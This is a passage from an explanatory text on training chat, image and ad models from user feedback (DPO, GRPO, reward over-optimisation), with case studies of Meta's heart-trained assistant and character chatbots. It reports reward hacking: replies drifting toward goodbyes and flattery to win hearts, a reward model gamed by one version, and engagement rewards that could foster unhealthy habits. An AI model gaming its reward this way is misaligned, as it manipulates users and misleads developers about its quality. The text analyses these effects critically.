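In its original form, DPO learns from a fixed collection of pairs. *Online* DPO makes new pairs during training. The current policy writes two or more outputs for each prompt, and a judge decides which is better. Because people would be too slow and expensive, the version described in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses another language model as the judge. The open models in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) were also trained this way. Their developers kept only the prompts from an existing preference dataset, had the current policy write new answers, scored them,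 and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for each prompt.

The natural user signal here is a choice between alternatives, as when ChatGPT occasionally shows two answers side by side or a Midjourney user picks from several pictures. The company can train the generator on those choices directly, or use them to train a reward model that judges new pairs. But each choice shows only which output the user preferred, not how strongly.

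### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several outputs for the same prompt, taking into account the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it as a version of the older proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of the outputs being compared.

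One step with the four stories goes as follows.

1. The policy writes the lighthouse story, the two rabbit stories and the dragon story.
2. The reward model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0.
3. The mean is 0.5. The differences from it are −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.5, and the average of their squares is 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3.
4. Dividing each difference by 0.3 gives the *advantages*: −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67.
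5. Every word fragment in a story receives that story's advantage. The update makes the dragon story's fragments more probable in the places where they occurred and those of the other three less probable, the lighthouse story's most of all.
6. The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model, and the next prompt begins with new stories.

If the developer makes several updates from one group, a limit called clipping removes the incentive to change any fragment's probability by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, if a fragment had a probability of 10% when the policy wrote it, the group provides no incentive to raise that probability above 12%.

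The rabbit stories lose probability although users like them reasonably well, because only their rewards relative to the rest of the group count. Rewards of 0.52, 0.54, 0.54 and 0.60 would produce exactly the same advantages, although the four stories are then nearly equal and the differences may be noise in the reward model. Lambert describes this as a bias towards groups with little variation. Leaving out the division removes the bias but gives less weight to a single success among many failures. If all the rewards are identical, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) points out that this becomes more common as a policy's outputs grow less varied.

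GRPO needs a score for every output in every group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, and no parent will rate 64 stories, so a reward model trained on user signals has to supply the scores. GRPO suits signals that are common enough for the reward model to predict well, such as whether the user sends another message, and it's convenient when a company wants to add several predicted signals together.

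The penalty is harder to apply correctly than the formula suggests, because nobody can sum over all texts and developers have to estimate the KL divergence from sampled outputs. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual GRPO code follows a slightly wrong gradient and so doesn't quite optimise the objective above. Another common choice, adding the simplest estimate to the loss, has no effect on average, so developers who use it are training without the penalty they intended. Subtracting the same estimate from the reward gives the right gradient. In the paper's tests on two models with seven and eight billion parameters, trained on mathematics, this version also did better, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

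### Why the outputs must be recent

These updates change the probabilities of particular texts. If the texts came from a much older model, training adjusts the probabilities of stories the policy no longer generates and provides no feedback on the ones it generates now. GRPO depends directly on recent outputs, because its advantages compare outputs with what the policy typically produces. DPO can learn from outputs from any source, but it learns less from them than from the policy's own.

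Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared offline and online training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts from WildChat, using an existing reward model to choose the best and worst answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4o, the original model won 32.0% of comparisons. Offline DPO, which uses answers written before training began, raised this to 39.4%. Online DPO, which uses answers from the current policy, raised it to 62.8%. Refreshing the model that wrote the answers only once every ten updates gave 61.1%, so slightly old data lowered the win rate only slightly. GRPO came close to online DPO, at 59.1%.

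*DeepSeekMath* found the same pattern when it compared rejection sampling from the starting model with rejection sampling from the current one. The two performed about equally at first, when the models still resembled each other, but sampling from the current model later did better. *Voxtral* (2025), which describes a model that answers spoken questions, also found online DPO more effective than offline DPO.

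When a company has a live product, the hearts it collected last month were given to outputs from last month's model. Training the policy directly on a log of this feedback is therefore always offline to some degree. With a reward model, the policy can be trained on new outputs, but the reward model itself learned from the old ones.

### When a higher reward stops helping

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when training heavily optimises a policy against a reward model that is only approximately right. Asking people would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a policy against those, and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose, levelled off and then fell, a pattern called *reward over-optimisation*.

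"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes the true score with simple curves. Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and let a and b be constants that depend on the reward model. For best-of-N sampling, the true score is d(a − bd), which peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. For reinforcement learning, it is d(a − b ln d). Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

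Selection is part of the explanation. If a reward model's errors vary as much as true quality does, the highest-scoring stories owe their scores about equally to quality and to errors in their favor, so about half of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues point out that, under their assumptions about the errors, this effect can shrink the gain but never reverse it. The true score can fall only if the errors get worse as the policy changes. For example, a reward model trained on ordinary stories has no data on stories with six cliffhangers. If stories with one cliffhanger received more hearts, it may well predict that stories with six will receive more still.

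The KL penalty didn't solve the problem in these experiments. It worked like stopping training early, and at any given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues, who used versions of GPT-3, warn that this result may depend on their settings. Removing the separate reward model doesn't help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that nearly the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true score. It also found that correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem.

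Lanchantin and colleagues saw milder versions of these problems on a more recent model. Answers to chat prompts grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so they chose which version of the policy to keep using a score that corrected for length. The model trained only on chat prompts also got worse at mathematics, which the reward barely covered, and its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

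The direct remedy is to keep the reward model up to date. *DeepSeekMath* describes retraining it on outputs from the current policy, mixed with 10% older data so that it doesn't forget them, and then making the current policy the new reference model. A company with users can do the same after each release. But each new reference model resets the KL penalty to zero, so the policy can move far from the original through many small steps.

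### One reply or a whole conversation

In a chat, the prompt is everything said so far. *Single-turn* training scores only the next reply and treats the earlier conversation as fixed. *Multi-turn* training has the policy generate a whole conversation, or several, and rewards it for the total score.

Multi-turn training barely changes the mathematics. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns models that carry out long tasks, derives the same solution with a long-run value Q in place of the immediate reward. Q is the total reward to expect if the policy gives this reply now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the dragon story earns 1.0 tonight but only 0.2 over the rest of the week, because bedtime has become a struggle. The rabbit story earns 0.4 tonight and 1.2 later. Single-turn training on tonight's reward favors the dragon story,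 but multi-turn training favors the rabbit story because its total is higher, at 1.6 compared with 1.2.

Single-turn training can still capture some long-term effects if the label records something that happens later. A company could label every story with whether the family returned the next day and train a reward model to predict that. The predictions would reflect which of the old model's stories tended to precede a return, but those stories may not have caused it. The reward model would also miss plans that work only across several replies. For example, asking for the child's favourite animal tonight and using it tomorrow would get little reward if the old model never used the answer.

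Multi-turn training can find such plans, but it needs a real or simulated user to respond to each reply. Long-term outcomes for real users take a long time to observe. Developers can use simulated users instead, but the policy then learns long-term effects on the simulator, which may differ from those on people. A single reward at the end also doesn't show which reply earned it, and Pan and colleagues describe scoring intermediate steps as a partial solution.

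A longer horizon does not improve the reward itself. If the total reward counts evenings of use, a policy scores well when the child can't fall asleep without it. Multi-turn training rewards the policy for creating that habit, while single-turn training on a single evening's heart does not.

### Image generators

Most of this also applies to images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until a picture appears. Liang and colleagues explain that developers can treat each denoising step as an action, as they do each word of an answer, and give the reward when the picture is finished. In GRPO, the model makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and each picture's advantage applies to the steps that produced it. In DPO, training compares the policy's denoising outputs for the chosen and the rejected picture with those of a frozen reference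 model. All these methods keep a KL penalty.

Old preference data causes the same problem for image models as for text models. *SAIL* (2026) describes how a diffusion model drifts away from a fixed set of preference data as it trains. It also notes that good preference data is harder to collect for images than for text, and that a single reward model often can't capture composition, realism and beauty at once. A user who picks one of four images doesn't indicate which of these qualities decided the choice.

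## Two chat products trained for engagement

Meta has published two unusually detailed accounts of training live chat products on what users do. Han and colleagues studied hearts on Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and included a user signal as a separate part of the reward. The other account covers invented characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. That team tried several user signals and ended up giving them only a minor role.

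### Why hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as good or bad, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

To check the link with long-term satisfaction, they looked at whether new users were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. They estimated how the odds of returning varied with the share of first-day messages the user had reacted to, controlling for how many prompts and image requests the user made that day. When the share with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. For the same difference in the share with thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

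These effects are small. If 30% of new users normally come back, 8% higher odds would raise that to 31.6%. A difference of ten percentage points is also 100 times the average message's 0.1% chance of getting a heart. And people who enjoy talking to an assistant may both leave hearts and come back, in which case persuading them to leave more hearts would not increase the number who return.

The best version in Meta's test raised the rate of heart reactions by 0.028 percentage points. Even if the link between hearts and retention were causal, that increase would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%, by this estimate. The team justified using hearts by their link with retention, but it reports only hearts from the live test, so outsiders can't check whether retention changed.

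### Predicting hearts

The reward model, which Han and colleagues call P[Love], is an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with a new output layer that estimates the probability of a heart. Its input is up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt and the reply. The training data had a million examples, 10% of them with hearts after upsampling.

The team tested P[Love] on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example. Its AUROC was 0.85, which means that it scored a random reply with a heart higher than a random reply without one 85% of the time. But the two replies usually come from different conversations. Hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a reward model could do fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, even if it couldn't distinguish good replies from bad ones.

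Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on separate answers can learn to rank two answers to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of answer pairs from Anthropic, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if not. The reward model trained on this data was only 3% less accurate at ranking than one trained on full pairs. This is encouraging, but the experiment left out the main difficulty with hearts, which is that the prompt alone is a strong predictor of whether an answer gets one. In the experiment, every prompt had an equal chance of a 1, so the prompt alone could not help predict the label.

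The most useful test compared P[Love] with the results of earlier A/B tests on ten versions of the assistant. The team had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged its P[Love] scores. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rate among live users in the A/B tests. Ten versions is a small sample, but even the bottom of the standard 95% confidence interval (about 0.80 to 0.99) is a strong correlation. Meta could use P[Love] before a release to identify updates that users would like less.

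None of the ten versions had been trained on hearts, though. Gao and colleagues showed that a reward model can be accurate about ordinary outputs but wrong about outputs from a policy optimised against it. When the team trained on P[Love], its average score rose by 18% in one version and 33% in another, while live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. P[Love] ranked the two versions correctly but overestimated both gains.

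### Three versions of Meta AI

The policy was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Besides P[Love], the reward included a helpfulness score and a safety score, both from reward models trained on annotators' judgements. Each had its own set of prompts. The team used rejection sampling, with four answers per prompt and a KL penalty.

The team trained three versions that differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

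| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts, relative to baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a million replies would draw about 1,000 hearts with the baseline, 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Han and colleagues conclude that the reward mainly changed the assistant's personality.

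They report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages mean very little, because the helpfulness model gives Bradley-Terry scores, which have no natural zero. The gap between two scores is more informative. The baseline scored 0.25 higher than the aggressive version, which implies about a 56% chance that the baseline's answer would be preferred. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. So the aggressive version lost a moderate amount of helpfulness, at least as measured by another reward model.

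Safety also got slightly worse, with violations rising by more than a percentage point in both versions, although Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety. They found that hearts and safety tended to move in opposite directions, which fits the finding that few people put a heart on a refusal.

### Counting prompts as if they were people

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the versions really drew hearts at the same rate. Han and colleagues calculate 0.034 for the 9.7% gain and about four in a billion for the 28% gain. Both calculations treat a million prompts as independent trials. But Meta assigned each user to a version, and one user sends several prompts. Those prompts aren't independent, because someone who likes leaving hearts may leave five in an evening, all for the same version.

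This is a familiar mistake in online experiments. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) explains that ignoring the correlation between data points from the same user makes results look more precise than they are. Dubarry (2015), in *Confidence intervals for AB-test*, gives the same warning about ad clicks, since one user may click several times.

The published figures imply that the 9.7% gain would stop being significant at the usual 5% level if the true variance were 17% larger than the team assumed. If users sent ten prompts each, a correlation of 0.02 between one user's prompts would be enough to increase the variance by that much. The 28% gain would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times larger than assumed. So the aggressive version almost certainly did draw more hearts. The moderate version probably did too, since P[Love] had predicted it,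 but the live test alone is weak evidence for that.

### A reward for saying goodbye

Users tend to leave hearts around farewells, so both versions learned from the reward to end conversations. They said "bye" more often than the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Han and colleagues give examples of replies that scored higher on P[Love] than the baseline's. When one user greeted the assistant partway through a chat, the baseline said hello and asked how it could help, while the higher-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user was unhappy, both replies offered sympathy and invited the user to talk, but the baseline ended by asking what was on the user's mind, and the higher-scoring reply ended with a list of resources.

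The team says it saw visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, which alone repeated its goodbyes turn after turn. But the moderate version already showed about three-fifths of the aggressive version's increase in "bye", along with about a third of its increase in hearts. The lower weight on P[Love] made the habit less conspicuous but does not seem to have removed it.

The word "bye" itself explains little of the gain in hearts. If replies containing it are twice as likely to get a heart, two more of them in every hundred replies would raise the overall rate by about 2%. Shorter conversations could matter much more, because the team counts hearts per prompt. If people leave their heart at the end of a conversation, a model that wraps up after eight exchanges instead of ten would raise the rate by 25% without earning any more hearts. The paper doesn't report hearts per user or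 prompts per conversation, which would show how much of the gain came from these endings.

Han and colleagues propose counting P[Love] only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, so that a goodbye gets no credit unless the user is leaving. They didn't test this. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) takes up their idea of learning from live reactions, but predicts several user behaviours over different periods instead of one reaction. A developer can then penalise a reply for some of those behaviours, and notice when hearts rise at the expense of something else.

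### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

People who use Meta's apps can create an AI character, such as a sarcastic pirate, and share it with others. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model that plays these characters, all built on Llama 3.1. Meta tested the first seven internally and in small trials, launched the product in July 2024, and released eight more versions by spring 2025. The stated goal was engagement, and each version went through the same cycle.

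1. The team filters logged conversations for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and adjusts the mix. At least 10% must be opening exchanges, and no character may supply more than 3%.
2. Annotators read the character's description, the conversation and two possible replies, and rank the replies by how engaging they are. They also flag stock phrases and needless refusals, and rewrite poor replies. Some chat with the characters themselves and try to push them out of role.
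3. The team trains reward models. The main one has 70 billion parameters and learns from the annotators' rankings. Smaller ones predict user signals, including hearts, thumbs, written complaints and whether the user sends another message within ten minutes.
4. The policy first learns to imitate high-scoring replies, which the team collects by rejection sampling. A little DPO then fixes urgent problems of style and safety, and online reinforcement learning raises the score from the main reward model.
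5. If a version passes the team's offline checks, it goes into a seven-day A/B test against the current model, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

Annotators therefore supplied most of the reward, while users supplied the conversations and the A/B test results used to judge each version. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on annotators because the team could control the quality of their data, whereas user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

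### What the weekly tests found

Nie and colleagues measured engagement in two ways. *Engagement breadth* is the share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged with the product, averaged over all users in the group. If the periods are days, someone who chats on two of the seven days scores 2/7. *Engagement depth* is the total amount of engagement per user, averaged only over users who engaged at all. They don't say exactly which actions count as engagement, though an appendix gives daily participation and total messages sent as examples.

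Depth can mislead unless it is read together with the other measure, because each version of the model affects who is in the average. Suppose 100 people send 20 messages each. If a better model attracts 20 more people who send five each, depth falls from 20 to 17.5 even though nobody has sent fewer messages. If those casual users left, depth would rise back to 20.

The table shows the changes for the eight released versions, with 95% margins of error. It also gives each version's *win rate*, which is how often the main reward model rated that version's reply above the previous version's reply to the same prompt. The team calculated separate win rates for conversations with internal testers and with real users.

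| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal | Win rate, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (± 1.3) | +3.5% (± 4.4) | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% (± 1.0) | +1.4% (± 4.5) | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% (± 1.2) | +3.8% (± 3.5) | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% (± 1.0) | +18.2% (± 2.5) | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% (± 0.4) | −2.9% (± 2.7) | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (± 0.6) | +19.4% (± 2.3) | 57.3% | 58.8% |
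| 14 | +8.8% (± 2.4) | +11.2% (± 3.9) | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% (± 0.5) | +5.0% (± 1.0) | 50.3% | 55.7% |

In Nie and colleagues' results, six of the eight versions improved both measures. They say seven did, but breadth fell slightly for version 8. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 improved both by more than the margin of error. These margins are more trustworthy than those in the study of hearts, because Nie and colleagues added up each user's activity before calculating the variance.

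Some of the gains came from new features. In version 9, characters began making pictures on request. In a separate test, this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole version did. In version 10, characters also began sending pictures unprompted, which the team says was the main reason for that version's gain in breadth. The large gains in depth came later, so pictures probably don't explain them, but each release changed several things at once.

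The product also became better at staying in character. In conversations with internal testers, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions, as judged by a language model, fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. The specialisation made the product worse at mathematics. Version 7 solved 50.5% of the problems on a hard test, against 68.0% for the team's baseline Llama model. Later versions recovered about half of the loss.

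### The failure of version 12

Version 12 should have been the best so far according to the reward model, which scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations with real users. Yet people who used it engaged 2.9% less deeply, and breadth of engagement hardly changed. On conversations with internal testers, the same kind of comparison gave version 12 a win rate of only 43.7%.

Nie and colleagues diagnose over-optimisation, and other results in the paper make this plausible. The reward model judged new replies poorly until it was trained on similar ones. When trained on annotations up to September 2024, it agreed with the annotators on 57% of the pairs from logged conversations in the October batch. On pairs from live chats with annotators, it agreed on 50%, which is no better than chance. After training on the October data as well, it reached 72% and 64%.

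The judgements were also noisy. In a separate experiment, three annotators reviewed each pair. When the team scored the reward models against a single annotator's choice, accuracy stayed around 60% even after training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to between 71% and 73%. If a policy wins 70% of comparisons scored by such a reward model, many of those wins may well be due to the reward model's errors.

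After version 12, the team adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. This limit makes sense if a very high win rate is more likely to come from errors than from a sudden improvement in quality.

Little evidence supports the exact limit. Version 11 had a win rate of 66.5% on user conversations and was one of the best releases. Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 respected the new limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth of all. It was under the limit only according to a second reward model, which scores both replies together and put it at 64.0%. The gap between win rates on the two kinds of conversation looks like a better warning sign, though the evidence for it comes from one failure. That gap was 27 percentage points for version 12 and never more than 11 for any other release.

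### Fresh conversations and fuller comparisons

Two A/B tests compared training methods, starting from the same model each time. In the first, one version trained on users' conversations with the latest model, and the other on conversations with older models. Training on the latest model's conversations increased depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

Lanchantin and colleagues had already found that training works better on replies from the current policy. Here the policy wrote new replies in both cases, and only the preceding conversations differed. Those conversations matter because the team used single-turn training. A policy that replies differently from its predecessor will lead users into different conversations, and it needs to be trained on those.

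The second test compared GRPO with online DPO. GRPO increased breadth by 1.52%. Nie and colleagues give no figure for depth and no margin of error. They suggest that GRPO did better because it uses the scores of all the replies in a group. This is the method's expected advantage, but one comparison can't show whether the gain came from that or from differences in tuning.

The team also changed how it picked prompts. At first it chose prompts whose replies scored badly, hoping to train on hard cases. This selected four times too many romantic and other role-play conversations, because Bradley-Terry scores aren't comparable between prompts and long conversations happened to score low. The team switched to prompts where the scores of several replies were far apart, which indicates that the policy sometimes does well and sometimes badly.

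### Four ways a user signal misleads

Nie and colleagues built reward models for five user signals and kept two, the thumbs-up and the user sending another message. In a small study, both ranked versions largely as the main reward model did. The team still decided not to use them as a reward in reinforcement learning because it found four biases.

- Users often ignore a clarifying question and save their thumbs-up for the full answer that follows. The reward model then learns to prefer long answers to questions, even when asking was the right thing to do.
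- Thumbs-up often come at the end of a conversation, next to thanks, compliments and good-nights. The reward model learns to like flattery, a problem that Nie and colleagues link to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and making pictures. A reward model can predict reactions by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
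- A user who was already pleased tends to go on giving favourable signals. The reward model learns to look at the user's mood in earlier turns and pays too little attention to the latest reply.

Biases from the type of use and the user's mood can still affect GRPO, even though it compares replies to the same prompt. If a reward model scores mostly the conversation, the differences between those replies' scores are small and largely accidental, and GRPO magnifies them.

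Nie and colleagues instead use the two signals as additional scores when they rank candidate replies for rejection sampling. They say this prevents over-optimisation. They cite version 12 as a further reason for caution, but don't explain what part user signals played in that version's reward.

Restricting the signal to ranking can't be the whole protection, however, because the Meta AI team also used rejection sampling and its model still learned to say goodbye. The difference is probably how much weight the signal gets. In the character product, annotators' preferences dominate the ranking and a reply has to pass a minimum score, whereas in the Meta AI project P[Love] was the reward for a whole set of prompts.

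### Catchphrases and emojis

The team monitored live traffic and found problems that the reward had not prevented. "OMG" appeared in 4.14% of replies, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%. Some replies looped until they hit the length limit. Characters often answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model scored English higher.

Nie and colleagues used emojis to test where such habits come from. In case the reward model was favoring replies that contained them, they removed all emojis from replies before scoring. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the policy copies the style of earlier turns in the conversation and then exaggerates it.

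Copying is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out another. Emojis tend to come with gushing words, which were still visible to the reward model. It may have rewarded those words, and emoji use could have risen with them. Training on conversations with the emojis removed would have separated the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

If the team is right, fresh conversations work best for training because they resemble what the current model will face. But they also contain the current model's habits. If one version says "OMG" a little too often, its successor learns from conversations that overuse it.

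The fixes change the training data as well as the reward. Before training, an automatic filter removes overused phrases and broken formatting from the examples and prompts. This reduced repeated phrases in live traffic by 60%. A penalty on overlong replies and a change to the DPO loss cut the loops by 58%. For Hindi, the team collected new preference pairs to correct the reward model, and the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a deliberately hard test.

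The team also keeps a growing list of surface features, such as length, emojis, formatting and particular phrases. It compares how often each one appears in the replies that annotators chose and rejected, and in those that passed and failed rejection sampling. If chosen replies contain far more emojis, the reward model is likely to learn to score emojis highly, so the team can rebalance the data before training it. The team then checks the policy after each stage of training to see which stage introduced a new pattern.

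This monitoring only catches features that somebody thought to list, and even then the record can be hard to interpret. Nie and colleagues say that emoji use rose sharply around versions 11 and 12, contributed to the failure and then returned to normal. But in their table, emojis appear in 15.9% of version 11's replies and 16.7% of version 12's, compared with 20.2% for version 10, and there are no figures for later versions. Perhaps they based their account on a different set of prompts. As published, the account doesn't explain why users liked version 12 less.

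### What a week of engagement leaves out

Meta ran all of these tests on its own products and chose what to publish. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from the chart behind the 0.95 correlation. Nie and colleagues publish only relative changes, so readers cannot tell how many more messages a week a 19.4% gain in depth represents. Outside researchers cannot repeat either study because they do not have access to the traffic.

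The short test windows are a problem because a character that suddenly behaves differently can be interesting for a week simply because it's new. The character team tested each version for seven days, and Han and colleagues don't say how long their test lasted. In Chai's thirty-day experiment, the reward that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention.

Users also change what they ask for once they have seen what a model can do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) works through a case in which two models both write usable routine emails 90% of the time, but one model's emails are much better. Users of the better model come to trust it with harder emails, where it fails more often, and its overall success rate drops to 81%, compared with 87% for the worse model. An A/B test would favour the worse model even though it is no better at any kind of email.

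The same mechanism can also make a model look better than it is. If a version trained on hearts draws people into the emotional conversations where hearts are common, the rate of hearts rises even if no reply has improved. Han and colleagues found higher rates within particular uses such as role-play, which partly answers this concern. But they don't report whether the mix of uses changed, which Li recommends publishing alongside the main result. Li's argument is theoretical and uses no data from Meta, so the size of the effect in these two products is unknown.

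Neither paper reports a measure of whether users were better off. Nie and colleagues list well-being among the purposes of the character product, alongside entertainment and social connection. But someone who sends 19% more messages to a character may be having more fun, avoiding friends or staying up too late, and engagement depth doesn't distinguish between these. The paper describes safety checks on characters, prompts and replies, but these screen for forbidden content and can't detect a habit that is bad for the user.

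Common Sense Media (2025), an American advocacy group for children, reported that Meta AI and its companion characters discussed self-harm, ignored requests for support and claimed to be real people. It recommended that nobody under 18 use them. Its testers were looking for failures, so the report doesn't show how common they are. It also can't show whether training for engagement caused them. Meta could investigate that with the experiments it already runs, which randomly assign users to different versions of the chatbot. It could ask a sample from each group how they are sleeping, how lonely they feel and whether they wish they had spent less time chatting.

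## Ads, subject lines and music

Users react to an advertisement, an email subject line or a short music clip on its own, whereas in a chat it's often unclear which reply they are reacting to. They click on the item or don't, or they choose between two items. A company can also change the item and keep everything else the same, so that a difference in clicks reflects the item.

### Turning old ads into a reward

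Advertisers on Facebook can type an ad and have a language model suggest other wordings. They can use, edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions of the text. Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best. The tool launched in November 2023 with a model that imitated good rewrites. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe a later model, AdLlama, in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. Meta trained AdLlama on clicks, using a method they call *reinforcement learning with performance feedback*.

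The preference data came from ads written by people. Many advertisers had already tried several texts for the same ad, keeping the image, title and target audience fixed. The team paired these texts and labelled as preferred the one with the higher *click-through rate*, the share of views that led to a click. They kept English texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, which gave about seven million pairs.

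Comparing texts within one ad cancels out differences between kinds of ad, such as restaurant and property ads. A reward model trained to predict the click-through rate of single texts was worse at ranking similar texts, so the team trained the model on pairs instead, using the Bradley-Terry loss. This model picked the better text in about 57% of pairs it hadn't seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

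Some of its errors must come from chance in the labels. At a click-through rate of 3%, 2,000 views produce about 60 clicks. A text whose true click-through rate is 10% higher would average 66, but it would still lose the comparison about 29% of the time.

The team then trained the imitation model, a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, using PPO. The reward was the reward model's score minus a KL penalty and a length penalty. Without the length penalty, the model wrote ads that were too long. With enough training, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant even as the score kept rising. The team used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgements to choose which version to keep. AdLlama never learned from clicks on its own ads, so this was a single round of offline training.

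### The ten-week test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to about half of 34,849 advertisers in the United States and the imitation model to the rest. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The analysis treats each advertiser as one observation, which avoids the mistake in the study of hearts.

| Outcome | Imitation model | AdLlama | Change (95% confidence interval) |
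|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate, adjusted | about 3.1% | about 3.3% | +6.7% (0.7% to 13.2%) |
| Click-through rate, raw | 3.04% | 3.44% | +13% (4% to 23%) |
| Ad variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% (12% to 25%) |

The intervals for the changes are calculated from the published standard errors and group intervals. The adjusted figure accounts for each advertiser's earlier click-through rate, industry, budget and other characteristics. It's half the raw figure, probably because the AdLlama group happened to include advertisers whose ads would have done better anyway. The adjusted figure is therefore more reliable, but its interval runs from almost no gain to a large one.

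The number of ads per advertiser barely changed, so advertisers with AdLlama ran more versions of each ad. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions, which is reasonable because nobody had to use them. But more versions also give the delivery system more to choose from, and some of the 6.7% increase in click-through rate may come from that rather than from better wording. The test also compared two models, so it doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

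### When most items get few views

In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) compared generated product titles with human-written ones for a large shopping platform. They first trained a model with DPO on 50,000 pairs in which the generated title had a higher click-through rate than the human one. This attempt failed, as the model's titles beat the human titles only 42.1% of the time.

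The team attributes this to noise, since few products got many views in a two-week test. Models trained on products with at most 100 views ranked well-measured pairs correctly 52.3% of the time, versus 57.6% for those trained on products with more than 500. Keeping only the winning titles probably made the problem worse, because when several titles are compared on only a few clicks, many of the winners win by chance.

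To remedy this, the team ran each test twice, in parallel, on separate groups of users. A pair with the same winner both times gets full weight in training, and any other pair gets half. Larger differences in click-through rate also count for more. The team combined this with a method for making the candidate titles more varied. Chen and colleagues report that since late 2024 the system's titles have drawn 1.11% more clicks per view than human titles, and 1.02% more revenue per thousand views.

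### Fluent subject lines that lost clicks

An earlier system, from 2023, shows why a company might want a reward model. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, emails users posts that might interest them. The subject line used to be the first few words of the post. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the results when the company tried subject lines from ChatGPT.

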